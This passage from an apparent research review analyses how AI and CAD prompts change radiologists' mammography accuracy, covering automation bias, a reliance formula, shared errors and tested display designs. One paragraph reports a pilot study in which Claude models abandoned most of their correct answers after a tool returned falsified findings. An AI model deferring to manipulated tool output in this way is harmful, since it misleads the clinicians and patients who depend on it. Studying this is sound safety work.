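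The correct BI-RADS categories also came from radiologists rather than from biopsies. Half of the cases came from the same collections as the AI's training data, so the AI may have learned how the radiologists who labelled those images tended to grade. If so, following the AI would bring a reader closer to the radiologists' categories without necessarily helping her find more cancers. There were two readers at each level, so the results also depend heavily on individuals.

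*Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* (Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin and colleagues, 2025) reports that some readers' accuracy fell slightly with AI. Two trainees and two general radiologists in Malaysia read 434 mammograms, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. They used the same software version as the Italian readers.

| Reader | Area under the curve without AI | Area under the curve with AI |
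|---|---|---|
| Trainee R1 | 0.811 | 0.799 |
| General radiologist, 12 years | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| General radiologist, 6 years | 0.779 | 0.819 |
| Trainee R4 | 0.741 | 0.814 |

Ramli Hamid and colleagues mention automation bias when they discuss the two decreases, but changes this small could easily be due to chance. The lower a reader's unaided score, the more she gained. This could be because the AI brought the readers' scores closer together, but it could also be regression to the mean.

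According to the abstract, AI significantly improved every measure for all reader groups. But in the results table, the P values for the average changes are between .14 and .31, and individual readers got worse on several measures.

The data have more serious problems. Without AI, the general radiologist with six years' experience graded 72 of the 434 mammograms as suspicious or worse. Since 358 of the mammograms showed no cancer, her specificity would have been about 80% or higher even if all 72 were false alarms. The table gives it as 53.9%. The study is therefore weak evidence for either a benefit or a harm.

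### Why average gains can hide losses on AI errors

These results are consistent with the experiments in which wrong AI outputs misled readers. The AI was right about most cases in the Italian and Singaporean studies, so the averages mostly reflect how readers did when its output was correct. The researchers also didn't compare readers' performance with and without AI on the cases that the AI got wrong.

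In the Italian study, the AI missed only 5 of the 30 cancers. Brancato and colleagues also simulated double reading, counting a cancer as found if either the AI or a radiologist reading alone had found it. Average sensitivity was 91.8%, or about 27.5 cancers. Since the AI found 25 of those, radiologists reading alone must have found, on average, about 2.5 of the 5 cancers it missed.

With AI, readers found an average of 25.4 of the 30 cancers, a sensitivity of 84.5%. The AI marked 25 of the cancers and missed five, of which readers would have found about 2.5 on their own. The published sensitivity is consistent with readers still finding those 2.5 and about 22.8 of the marked cancers, or with their losing half of the 2.5 and finding about 24.1 of the marked cancers. Taib and colleagues found a loss of nearly half on cancers that the AI missed, so the Italian readers could have suffered the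 same harm and still improved by 15 points overall.

The drop in false alarms could also hide harm. The AI wrongly flagged about 29 of the 270 breasts without cancer. Without AI, the average reader wrongly flagged about 25, only 8 of which the AI had also flagged. With AI, the average reader wrongly flagged about 22. Readers may have followed some of the AI's false alarms while dropping more of their own.

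Goh and colleagues count how often readers disagreed with the AI and which was right. The counts match the readers' accuracy with AI, not without it, so they evidently come from the second session. Combined with the sensitivity and specificity figures, they imply that the AI missed 51 cancers and wrongly flagged 23 women. The following percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Reading with AI | Junior residents | Senior residents | Consultants |
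|---|---|---|---|
| Found, of the 199 cancers the AI flagged | 72% | 73% | 80% |
| Found, of the 51 cancers the AI missed | 21% | 29% | 32% |
| Recalled, of the 23 women the AI wrongly flagged | 13% | 11% | 14% |
| Recalled, of the 227 women the AI correctly cleared | 3% | 3% | 2% |

All three groups did much worse on the cancers that the AI missed, probably partly because those cancers were harder to detect. The counts don't include the same readers' unaided decisions on these 51 cancers, so they don't show how many the readers missed because of the AI. A 10-point drop in sensitivity on these cancers would lower overall sensitivity by only about 2 points.

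The counts provide little evidence that the AI's errors misled junior residents more than consultants. The juniors' detection rate was 11 percentage points lower than the consultants' for cancers the AI missed, but it was also 8 points lower for cancers the AI flagged. The three groups followed the AI's false alarms about equally often, in no more than about one case in seven.

In the VersaMammo study, by contrast, the AI's suggested categories were probably often wrong, given its macro-F1 of 52.9%. Junior radiologists could still benefit because they scored only 36.5% alone. A reader who copies an AI that is right more often than she is will make fewer errors overall, even though she repeats the AI's errors and gives up some of her own correct answers. Huang and colleagues' main results don't separate the cases where the AI suggested the wrong category, so they don't show how many correct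 answers the juniors gave up.

Most of these researchers have the data to measure such losses. In the reader studies, the same people judged the same cases with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each reader's two decisions on every case the AI got wrong. Goh and colleagues say they plan to analyse the cases where readers and the AI disagreed.

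## How reader skill, AI accuracy and reliance combine

AI can improve a reader's average while causing her to lose cases that she would have got right alone. For a decision with two possible answers, such as whether to recall a woman, the net effect is:

Change in accuracy = P(AI right, reader wrong) × f1 − P(AI wrong, reader right) × f2

The first probability is the share of cases that the AI gets right and the reader would get wrong on her own. In those cases, f1 is the chance that she adopts the AI's answer. The second probability is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong and she would get right on her own. In those cases, f2 is the chance that she gives up her right answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula to compare ways of combining human and AI judgements.

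The formula holds only if readers never change an answer that the AI agrees with. They sometimes do, for example when a prompt on healthy tissue leads a reader to recall a woman whose cancer the reader and the AI both missed. The formula also fits BI-RADS categories poorly, because a radiologist can switch from one wrong category to another. A reader who sees the AI's output from the start may never form her own answer. For her, f2 has to cover every case that she would have got right alone but gets wrong with AI, whether she changed her mind or never looked in the right place.

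### A novice and an expert

Suppose a novice gets 60% of cases right alone, with an f1 of 0.80 and an f2 of 0.75. An expert gets 85% right alone, with an f1 of 0.50 and an f2 of 0.45. These values are invented, and for now we assume that the AI's errors are independent of the readers' errors.

If the AI is right 90% of the time, then in 36% of all cases the AI is right and the novice would be wrong on her own (0.9 × 0.4). She adopts its answer in 80% of those cases and gains 28.8 percentage points in accuracy. In another 6% of all cases, the AI is wrong and she would be right on her own (0.1 × 0.6). She gives up her correct answer in 75% of those and loses 4.5 points, so her net gain is 24.3 points.

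| AI accuracy | Change for the novice | Novice's accuracy with AI | Change for the expert | Expert's accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.243 | 0.843 | +0.029 | 0.879 |
| 0.7 | +0.089 | 0.689 | −0.062 | 0.788 |
| 0.5 | −0.065 | 0.535 | −0.154 | 0.696 |

The AI's errors mislead the novice more often. When the AI is wrong, the novice's accuracy falls by 45 points, from 60% to 15%, while the expert's falls by 38 points, from 85% to 47%. But as the AI becomes less accurate, the expert is the first to do worse with it than without it, because she has fewer errors for it to correct and more right answers to lose.

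When the AI is right, both readers get about 92% of cases right. An experiment that didn't also test them without AI would find that their accuracy was lower when the AI was wrong, by 77 points for the novice and 46 for the expert. Dratsch and colleagues reported a similar pattern. These gaps would be the same at every level of AI accuracy in the table, so the experimenters couldn't tell from them whether the AI had raised the novice's overall accuracy by 24 points or lowered it by 6.

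Under the formula, a reader breaks even when the AI's odds of being right equal her own odds multiplied by f2/f1. If f1 and f2 are equal, she breaks even with an AI exactly as accurate as she is. The novice in the example breaks even at an AI accuracy of about 58% and the expert at about 84%. For the expert to break even at 58% with the same f1, she would have to give up only about 12% of her right answers when the AI is wrong.

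### How often people change their answers

Berger and colleagues estimated both rates from ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopy and spotting faked videos, but not reading mammograms. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, so f2 is about 0.20.

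The AI correctly disagreed with the person in 21% of cases and wrongly disagreed in 13%, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. The paper's direct comparison of people with and without AI gives a gain of about 3 points, roughly in line with that prediction.

Radiologists may give up right answers more readily than that. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists saw the AI's output after an initial reading. They abandoned a correct first impression for a wrong AI recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (34%). If some of the 180 first readings were already wrong, the share of right answers they gave up was higher. For cancers the AI missed, the medians that Taib and colleagues reported imply an f2 of about 0.45, since readers scored 71% alone and 32 percentage points lower with AI.

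Such estimates are scarce for clinicians. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used a measure equivalent to f1 and nine used one equivalent to 1 − f2. However, 20 of the 22 recruited novices, mostly lay people or online workers. A more common measure, usually called over-reliance, counts every wrong AI answer that a person ends up agreeing with, even if they would have made the same mistake alone, so it overstates how many errors the AI causes.

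### Cases that are hard for both the reader and the AI

Readers and AI tend to miss the same cancers, contrary to the assumption in the worked example. Patient Care reported on a CAD study, apparently the one by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists working alone found 82.7% of the cancers that CAD marked and 37.4% of those it did not mark.

Newer systems show a similar pattern on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up. The system found 54.1% of all cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, but only 25% of interval cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that another commercial system correctly classifies most cancers found at screening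 but only about half of interval cancers. Some interval cancers are invisible to both readers and AI on the earlier mammogram.

The more often the reader and the AI are wrong on the same cases, the less the AI can help or harm the reader's accuracy. In 1,000 cases, the expert from the example is wrong on 150, and an AI that is right 90% of the time is wrong on 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 15 cases, so the AI could correct 135 of her errors and mislead her on 85 cases she had right. If both are wrong on 60 cases instead, the AI could correct only 90 of her errors and mislead her on only 40 cases she had right. Her net gain barely changes, from 29 cases to 27.

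The expert's gain barely changes because the overlap removes 45 cases from each side and her f1 and f2 are almost equal. A reader who was better at rejecting wrong answers would lose more from the overlap. With an f2 of 0.15 instead of 0.45, the expert would gain about 55 cases if errors were independent and 39 if they overlapped.

Shared failures can do more harm if readers respond differently to hard cases. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, readers mainly withdrew findings they had been unsure about. So f2 is probably highest for doubtful findings, which are also the ones the AI is most likely to miss.

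Some evidence also suggests that readers reject the AI's correct answers on hard cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a simulation with 50,000 British women in which AI replaced the second of two readers. Twenty-two readers then settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. They overruled many of the AI's unnecessary recalls, but also its recalls of some women whose cancers were found only between screenings or at the next round.

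Suppose the expert follows the AI in 80% of the 40 cases where it could mislead her (f2 = 0.80) and in 30% of the 90 where it could correct her (f1 = 0.30). She then loses 32 correct readings and gains 27, so she gets five fewer cases right with AI support than without it, even though her accuracy alone and the AI's accuracy are the same as before.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, dealt with this problem by dividing cases into classes and calculating the reader's errors separately for each. Their illustrative figures for cancers were:

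| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| CAD fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses a marked cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses an unmarked cancer | 18% | 90% |

If 90% of the cancers in a screening programme are easy, readers miss 18.9% of all cancers. In a trial where only 80% are easy, the same readers using the same software would miss 23.5%. If CAD failed one-tenth as often on easy cancers, the miss rate in screening would fall only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%, even though they are much rarer, because CAD fails on them more often and its failures affect the reader more.

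Strigini and colleagues warn against treating the last two rows of the table as cause and effect. Even within one class, the cancers that CAD leaves unmarked may be harder to detect than those it marks, so readers could miss more of them even if CAD had no influence. They also point out that a large change in the case mix could alter how people read, which is a concern in screening because of the low-prevalence effect.

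### Separate sums for cancers and healthy women

The formula has to be applied separately to women with cancer and healthy women, because f1 and f2 describe different behaviour in each group. For a woman with cancer, f1 is the chance that the reader accepts a correct AI mark on a cancer she would have missed, and f2 is the chance that she drops a correct finding that the AI didn't mark. For a healthy woman, f1 is the chance that the reader drops a false alarm of her own, and f2 is the chance that she recalls the woman because of a false AI mark.

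A reader's rates can differ greatly between the two groups. Readers in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues were quite willing to drop a finding that the AI hadn't marked, whether or not it was cancer, but very unwilling to add one that the AI had marked.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading because cancer is rare. If AI raises a reader's sensitivity by 5 percentage points and lowers her specificity by half a point, then among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, she finds three more cancers and recalls about 50 more healthy women. Her overall accuracy falls by about half a point. In a test set where half the women have cancer, the same changes would raise her accuracy by 2.25 points.

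In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 points on cancers the AI missed. If an AI misses 10% of cancers, a loss of that size lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, and readers can offset it by gaining 3.6 points on the other 90%. If it misses 35%, as in that study's case set, they need to gain 17.2 points on the rest. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, a Japanese study, the AI missed 27 of 127 cancers. At that rate, readers would need to gain 8.6 points on the rest.

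Readers may not have much room to improve. In the CAD study that Patient Care reported, radiologists working without CAD found 82.7% of the cancers that CAD marked, so they could have gained at most 17.3 percentage points. With CAD, their sensitivity rose by 0.4 points for marked cancers and fell by 7.3 points for unmarked ones. At those rates, CAD lowers overall sensitivity if it fails to mark more than about 5% of cancers.

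But the loss also depends on how well readers perform without AI. Readers who would find 71% of the cancers the AI misses, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, can lose far more than readers who would find 37%. If both groups used the AI and missed 45% of the cancers they would have found in this set, the first group would lose about 32 percentage points and the second about 17. The second group would then need about half as large a gain on the other cancers to offset its loss.

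### The most skilled readers in the British CAD trial

Povyakalo and colleagues looked for such opposite effects in the British trial, where CAD had made no significant difference on average. The trial's researchers had reported no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently.

The reanalysis used readings without CAD to measure each cancer's difficulty and each reader's discriminating ability. Difficulty was the share of the 50 readers who missed the cancer. Discriminating ability was sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where 0 means recalling women at random and 1 means making no errors. Readers' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

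Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two logistic regression models, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without. Each estimated the chance that a reader of a given ability would recall a woman with a cancer of a given difficulty. The models could include curved effects and interactions between ability and difficulty, but a stepwise procedure added a term only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty for complexity. The researchers subtracted one model's estimate from the other's to estimate the effect of CAD for any combination of reader ability and cancer difficulty.

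The largest estimated benefit was 8.7 points, for a reader slightly below average on cancers that 28% of readers missed. The largest estimated harm was 22.5 points, for the most able reader on cancers that half of the readers missed. The researchers used a map of these estimates to choose the cutoffs for their two main results, a 1.6-point gain for 44 readers on easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) and a 14.5-point loss for the six most discriminating readers on harder ones.

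| | Easier cancers (45) | Harder cancers (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the 44 less discriminating readers without CAD | 89.8% | 29.3% |
| Found by the six most discriminating readers without CAD | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Correctly marked by CAD | 82.2% | 26.7% |

These figures fit the formula in one respect, because CAD failed on most of the cancers that readers found hard, so it could seldom help readers with those and could often mislead them. However, the figures imply that CAD correctly marked 41 of the 60 cancers, while the paper elsewhere gives 45. If the other four were all harder cancers, CAD correctly marked 8 of the 15 harder ones, and the overlap between the cancers it failed on and those readers found hard was weaker than it appears.

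The loss among the six readers is based on only about 90 decisions on the harder cancers. They got about 13 fewer right with CAD, a fall of 14.5 points. The other 44 readers got about 32 more right out of nearly 2,000. The confidence intervals also don't account for the dividing lines being chosen after the fact, so the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

Higher unaided accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain the loss. If the errors of readers and CAD were independent within the harder group, the six readers would have had to give up about half of the unmarked cancers they found alone, even if CAD's marks never helped them. That rate is plausible because it is close to the one implied by Taib and colleagues. But at the same rate, the other 44 readers would have lost about 10 points on the same cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues report no significant effect of CAD on less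 sensitive readers in difficult cases. Either the six were unusually ready to abandon their own findings or their scores without CAD were partly due to luck.

Over-reliance explains another result less easily. When Povyakalo and colleagues fitted the models only to cancers that CAD had marked correctly, they estimated that the most able reader's chance of recalling a moderately difficult cancer fell from 70.5% without CAD to 27.7% with it. Alberdi and colleagues found something similar in the trial's written reports. Correct marks reduced less effective readers' chance of missing a moderately difficult cancer by up to 10 percentage points, but the top 10% to 20% of readers missed more of these cancers with CAD.

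A reader who follows the software too closely shouldn't miss cancers that it has marked. Skilled readers may have discounted the marks because so many were false, or false marks elsewhere on the image may have distracted them. The models may also be unreliable at the extremes, where they depend on one or two people. In their estimates, CAD made the least able reader about 30 points worse on fairly easy cancers that screening had found and 29 points better on harder ones. For interval cancers, the estimated pattern was the opposite, with large benefits on easy cancers and large harm on hard ones. It is hard to see why both would be true.

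The small gain among less discriminating readers is easier to believe because studies of newer systems found larger average gains. The loss among the six readers is a reason to test for the same effect in a larger group, with the cutoffs between skill levels chosen in advance.

### Three meanings of skill

Researchers use "skill" or "expertise" to mean years of experience, unaided accuracy, or the ability to tell when the AI is wrong. The formula includes only the last two, which affect the result differently.

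Many studies group readers by years of experience because these are easy to record, but they can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the large American study of general radiologists and breast specialists, the generalists had more years of experience but found fewer cancers before the practices introduced AI. The Italian readers' sensitivity without AI depended more on how many mammograms they read each year than on how long they had worked in breast imaging. Dratsch and colleagues also compared readers by experience. The more experienced groups were probably also more accurate without AI, but the researchers didn't measure this.

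If f1 and f2 stay the same, a reader with higher unaided accuracy has less to gain from AI and more to lose. Her own answer is also more likely to be right when the AI is wrong, so she will do better than a weaker reader on those cases even if both give up the same share of their right answers. A smaller gap between her accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong therefore doesn't establish that she is better at spotting the AI's errors.

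A reader who can spot AI errors has a high f1 and a low f2. Berger and colleagues measure this ability with signal detection theory, treating right advice as the target and wrong advice as the thing to reject. This separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) from a general willingness to follow advice. The expert in the worked example is no better than the novice at spotting AI errors, since her d′ is about 0.13 and the novice's is about 0.17, both close to zero. She follows less wrong advice only because she follows less advice overall. If she cut her f2 to 0.15 and kept her f1 at 0.50, an AI that was right 70% of the time would raise her accuracy by 1.4 points instead of lowering it by 6.2.

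Berger and colleagues also divided people into thirds by their unaided accuracy, using five datasets in which the same people had judged the same cases with and without AI. All three groups did better with AI than alone. But high and low performers did not differ systematically in how well they told right advice from wrong or in how willing they were to follow it. None of the tasks was mammography, where specialists may know more about how the software fails. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that accurate readers are good judges of AI advice.

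A reader who ignores the AI altogether will never be misled by it, so resisting wrong advice doesn't show that a reader can recognise it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) provides an example from AI systems rather than people. Four Claude models answered up to 20 yes/no questions about medical images, and could then consult a tool that returned false findings. The model with the highest unaided accuracy (90%) abandoned 83% of its right answers, while the one with the lowest (72%) abandoned only 8%. But the less accurate model gave the same answer to 16 of 18 questions whether the tool's finding was true or false, so it was mostly disregarding the tool. The pilot used few questions and different settings for different models, so it can't establish a general relationship between accuracy and deference.

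Even readers who are good at catching AI errors can end up less accurate if the AI makes too many of them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with second readers who followed a human one. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did, and final accuracy was 80.8% with an AI first reader and 85.0% with a human one.

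## Changes to display and instructions that have been tested

A good change to the display or the instructions would make readers less likely to give up a right answer when the AI is wrong, without making them less willing to accept its answer when it is right. The difference between readers' error rates when the AI is right and when it is wrong is a poor measure of success, because it also shrinks if readers do worse on the cases the AI gets right. Most experiments on such changes used untrained observers and did not test how well people did without the AI, so they can show that one arrangement works better than another, but not whether people would do better unaided.

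### Prompts on request

Prompts that appear only when the reader asks for them can't draw her attention before she has looked at the image. In Kunar's first experiment, 20 students judged 1,000 mammograms with automatic prompts and, in another session, with prompts on request. In the on-request session, the students answered first and could then look at the prompts and answer again. One image in ten contained a cancer, and the proportions of correct and incorrect prompts were about the same as in the earlier Warwick experiments.

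Readers who could request the prompts did so on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than with automatic prompts (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). The extra misses were mainly among cancers with a correct box, so showing prompts only on request lost some of the benefit of correct output. When the box was misplaced or missing, miss rates did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

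Some participants may not have been trying very hard. Kunar excluded one who responded to most images in under a fifth of a second, and discarded 14% of the others' answers as too fast or too slow. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues that awarded points for good performance, showing prompts on request did reduce the harm from wrong prompts. Kunar suggests that the points encouraged people to use the prompts more often.

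*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, published in 2010, tested a display that showed computer-aided detection (CAD) marks only on request. The readers were four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists who knew how to read mammograms. When a reader clicked on a spot she was inspecting, the workstation checked whether CAD had marked it and, if so, showed an outline and a score for how likely it was to be malignant. All other marks stayed hidden, so the system could help her judge a finding but couldn't point out one she had overlooked.

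The 120 cases included 40 cancers that Dutch screening readers had missed but that were visible in retrospect. Each reader read every case with and without CAD, and half of the cases came with CAD first, so practice shouldn't have favoured either condition. Each reader's score was the average share of cancers she located correctly at false alarm rates of up to 10%.

| Readers | Without CAD | With CAD on request | Reader and CAD scores combined by formula |
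|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists (5) | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Screening radiologists (4) | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The improvement with CAD on request was statistically significant for the nine readers together (P = .012). The researchers didn't test the two groups separately, but all five non-radiologists gained about 10 points or more. Three of the radiologists gained between 4 and 10 points, and the fourth lost 4.5.

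Without CAD, the non-radiologists did as well as the radiologists, so having more errors to correct doesn't explain why they gained more from it. They had practised on 60 cases and the radiologists on 10 to 30, and the extra practice may have taught the non-radiologists to use the scores better. They also looked at more of the CAD marks, including more of the false ones.

CAD had marked 33 of the 40 cancers, and the published results don't show how readers did on the other seven. A reader who clicks on a cancer and sees no mark may conclude that the spot is harmless. If so, showing prompts only on request would keep false marks from distracting her but would still lead her to dismiss cancers that CAD missed.

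*Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020), an experiment with untrained observers, gives some reason to worry about this. It used a similar system with computer-generated textures that resembled breast tissue, some of which contained clusters of calcium specks. When participants clicked on a spot and found a prompt, they typically reported a cluster there 93% of the time if the prompt was correct and 71% if it was false. When they found no prompt, they reported a cluster about 1% of the time. Most of those spots were empty, but 4 of the 40 clusters in each set had no prompt, and relying on the absence of a prompt would lead people to reject them.

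Overall, CAD on request made no significant difference in that experiment. Participants found 67.3% of the clusters without CAD and 65.7% with it, and raised about as many false alarms either way. They typically opened fewer than half of the correct prompts, which limited any benefit.

Kunar also describes a study by Hupse and colleagues that directly compared the two arrangements in trained readers. It found that prompts were more effective when readers requested them than when they appeared automatically. But cancer was common in the set of mammograms, and readers saw some of them more than once.

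### Reading before seeing the prompts

Seeing the prompts was mandatory in Kunar's second experiment. Twenty students answered each image without prompts, then saw the prompts and answered again. They missed 21% of cancers this way, compared with 29% when the prompts appeared with the image, and raised about as many false alarms in both cases.

The improvement came from cancers with a misplaced box. Results did not differ significantly for cancers without a box, and participants missed more of the correctly marked cancers when they read the image first (11% against 6%). Kunar suggests that people who had already judged an image normal were more inclined to dismiss a correct box.

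The overall advantage of reading first may be smaller than it looks. Kunar's statistical test gave the three kinds of cancer equal weight, although 60% of the cancers had a correct box. If the published averages also weight them equally, participants missed about 17% of all the cancers when they read first and 20% with automatic prompts. On those figures, automatic prompts would have led to fewer missed cancers than reading first if the software had correctly marked more than about three-quarters of the cancers.

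It is also unclear why reading the mammogram before seeing the box reduced misses when the box was in the wrong place. Participants spent only half a second on the second look, so they were probably not searching again. Kunar thinks they took the box as a sign that they had overlooked something and changed their answer to "present", which counted as correct even though the box was nowhere near the cancer. But that should also have caused more false alarms on normal images with a box, and it didn't. It seems more likely that they had often found the cancer before the box appeared and kept their answer. Asking participants to point to the cancer would help settle this.

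One objection to reading first is that readers may search less carefully if they know that prompts will follow. In an earlier eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, people looked at less of the image before prompts appeared than when no prompts were coming. Kunar argues that her results suggest otherwise, but she compared reading first with automatic prompts rather than with reading without CAD, so her participants may have searched less carefully too.

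According to Kunar, American regulators require radiologists who use CAD to view the image without it first. Results from clinicians suggest that this first reading limits the AI's influence but doesn't remove it. The Ankara residents who first graded mammograms without AI seldom changed the category they had chosen, but the radiologists whom Pesapane and colleagues tested gave up a correct first impression in about a third of cases. These results don't show whether the same clinicians would have made more errors if they had seen the AI's output from the start.

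### Warnings that the software can be wrong

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested whether warning people about CAD's errors changes how they use it. Each of its three experiments had 40 untrained participants. Before they started, half read about the drawbacks of CAD and half about its benefits.

A mild warning had no effect. Participants who read that CAD was likely to make them miss a cancer if they used it incorrectly did no better or worse than those who read that it greatly helped people find cancers.

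In the second experiment, the instructions warned one group that the boxes were often incorrect and ended, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them." The comparison group was asked to use the boxes. Half of the images contained a cancer. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place (P = .04) and raised fewer false alarms on normal images with a box (P = .03). When the box marked the cancer correctly, the two groups missed about the same share of cancers.

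When Kunar and Watson repeated this with cancers in only 10% of images, the warned group again raised fewer false alarms when the box was wrong (P = .005) but didn't miss significantly fewer cancers.

The strong warning therefore reduced some errors when the AI was wrong, without an obvious loss of benefit when it was right. But neither experiment had a group with neutral instructions. The researchers told the comparison group to use the boxes, and part of the difference may have arisen because that group followed them more than people normally would. With about 20 people in each group, the experiments could also have missed a modest loss of benefit. In Kunar and Watson's Bayesian analysis, the evidence for both improvements in the second experiment was weak.

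The warning also had no significant effect on detection of cancers without a box in either experiment. This isn't surprising, since telling people to ignore the boxes doesn't tell them to search more carefully when there is no box. But it suggests that such a warning would do little to prevent the error that experienced screening readers seem most prone to, missing a cancer because the software didn't mark it.

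Oddly, participants told to ignore the boxes still benefited from the correct ones. Kunar and Watson conclude that such prominent marks are very hard to ignore. If so, participants kept the benefit only because they didn't fully obey the instruction. A clinic that wanted its readers to use the software could hardly tell them to ignore its marks.

The warning was also more accurate than it would be for a good AI system. In the low-prevalence experiment, only 60 of the 305 boxes marked a cancer, so four out of five were wrong. Kunar and Watson recommend training clinicians to recognise when CAD is likely to fail, which is more practical than telling them to ignore it, but they did not test this. They also suggest that trainees might benefit most from such information, because less experienced readers may rely on CAD more.

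### Yes/no messages

People also rely on messages shown beside the mammogram. Patterson and Kunar ran four experiments with 152 untrained participants, each of whom took part in only one. In two experiments, a message appeared only when the software suspected cancer. It read "Cancer Present" in one and "Cancer Likely" in the other. In the remaining two, every image had a message, and images the software hadn't flagged were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

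Patterson and Kunar measured over-reliance on misses as the difference between the miss rates for unflagged and flagged cancers. This difference was larger in the experiments where every image had a message. Participants in those experiments also missed more cancers overall.

The two arrangements gave participants the same information, because the absence of a message always meant the software hadn't flagged the image. Patterson and Kunar had predicted that people would search more thoroughly without an explicit recommendation. Their results fit that prediction, although the experiments didn't measure where people looked.

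Participants had good reason to trust an "absent" message, because only 10 of the 190 images the software did not flag contained a cancer. Flags were less reliable, as only 20 of the 110 flagged images contained one.

Over-reliance when the software missed a cancer was also greater with "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely". But the less definite wording isn't necessarily better, because participants who saw "Cancer Likely" on some images missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar can't explain this result. Measured over-reliance was small in that experiment partly because people did badly when the software was right.

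Showing "Cancer Present" only on suspicious images led to the fewest misses overall. False alarms were about the same in all four experiments, so this is the best of the four designs on these results. However, the experiments had different participants, and no group worked without messages, so they can't show whether even this design helped.

Patterson and Kunar also discuss a proposal to give the images that the software flags to experienced readers and the rest to less experienced staff. They oppose this for mammography. If less experienced readers depend more on the software, they would be the most likely to miss the cancers it hadn't flagged.

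### Showing how confident the AI is

Readers could reject more of the AI's errors if they knew which outputs were least reliable. However, the confidence information they are shown has to be accurate, because people seem to follow it even when it isn't.

In the experiments by Du-Crow and colleagues, each prompt had a confidence value of up to 100. Participants accepted both correct and false prompts more often when the value was high. The values could hardly have helped them tell correct prompts from false ones, because the researchers gave the false prompts random values from the same distribution as the correct ones. The experiments therefore show that untrained observers follow uninformative confidence values, but not how they would use informative ones.

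A second experiment added a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. Most images with a cluster scored 10, but images without one had scores spread evenly over the range, so many were misleadingly high. On images that scored above 7, participants raised over a third more false alarms than they did on the same images without a score. They also found slightly more clusters with the scores (67.1% against 64.1%), but the difference could be due to chance.

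Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and colleagues presented a more informative display at RSNA's 2026 conference. As Hall describes it, the display sorts mammograms into three zones. In the first, the AI's positive result is reliable, and in the second, its negative result is reliable. In the third, the AI's result is uncertain and radiologists should rely on their own assessment.

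| Condition | Sensitivity | Share of negative results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reading without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with uncertainty zones | 95% | 94.6% |

Hall's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93% rather than 95%. Specificity and the area under the curve did not differ significantly between conditions. Readers evidently took part, since the results include unassisted reading, but Hall doesn't say how many, how skilled they were or how they did when the AI was wrong. The study was probably small, since the three sensitivities would fit 37, 44 and 57 correct answers out of 60, which could have come from three readers judging 20 cancers each. Bahl called for larger reader studies.

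About a third of the cases that readers judged normal without AI contained a cancer. In ordinary screening that share is a fraction of 1%, so this set of cases was very different.

Most of the gain must also have come from cases where the AI was confident and right. Suppose readers found 61.7% of the cancers in the uncertain zone, as they did overall without AI. Even if they found every cancer in the other two zones, they could have reached 95% only if the uncertain zone held no more than about 13% of the cancers. We therefore learn little from this result about whether the display protects readers from the AI's errors, which it can do only if those errors fall in the uncertain zone. If the AI confidently clears a woman who has cancer, the display may reassure the reader more than a missing prompt would.

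A Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom tested a rule under which the AI makes the recall decision alone when it is confident, and two radiologists read the mammogram when it isn't (HealthDay, *AI mammography interpretation model with uncertainty quantifications can reduce radiologist workload*, 2025). On more than 40,000 past examinations, the rule cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or cancer detection rates, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). Because the test used past examinations, it provides no evidence about how readers respond to an uncertainty display. In practice, no radiologist would read the confident cases, so the AI couldn't mislead a reader in those cases, but no reader could catch its mistakes either.

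### Combining independent judgements

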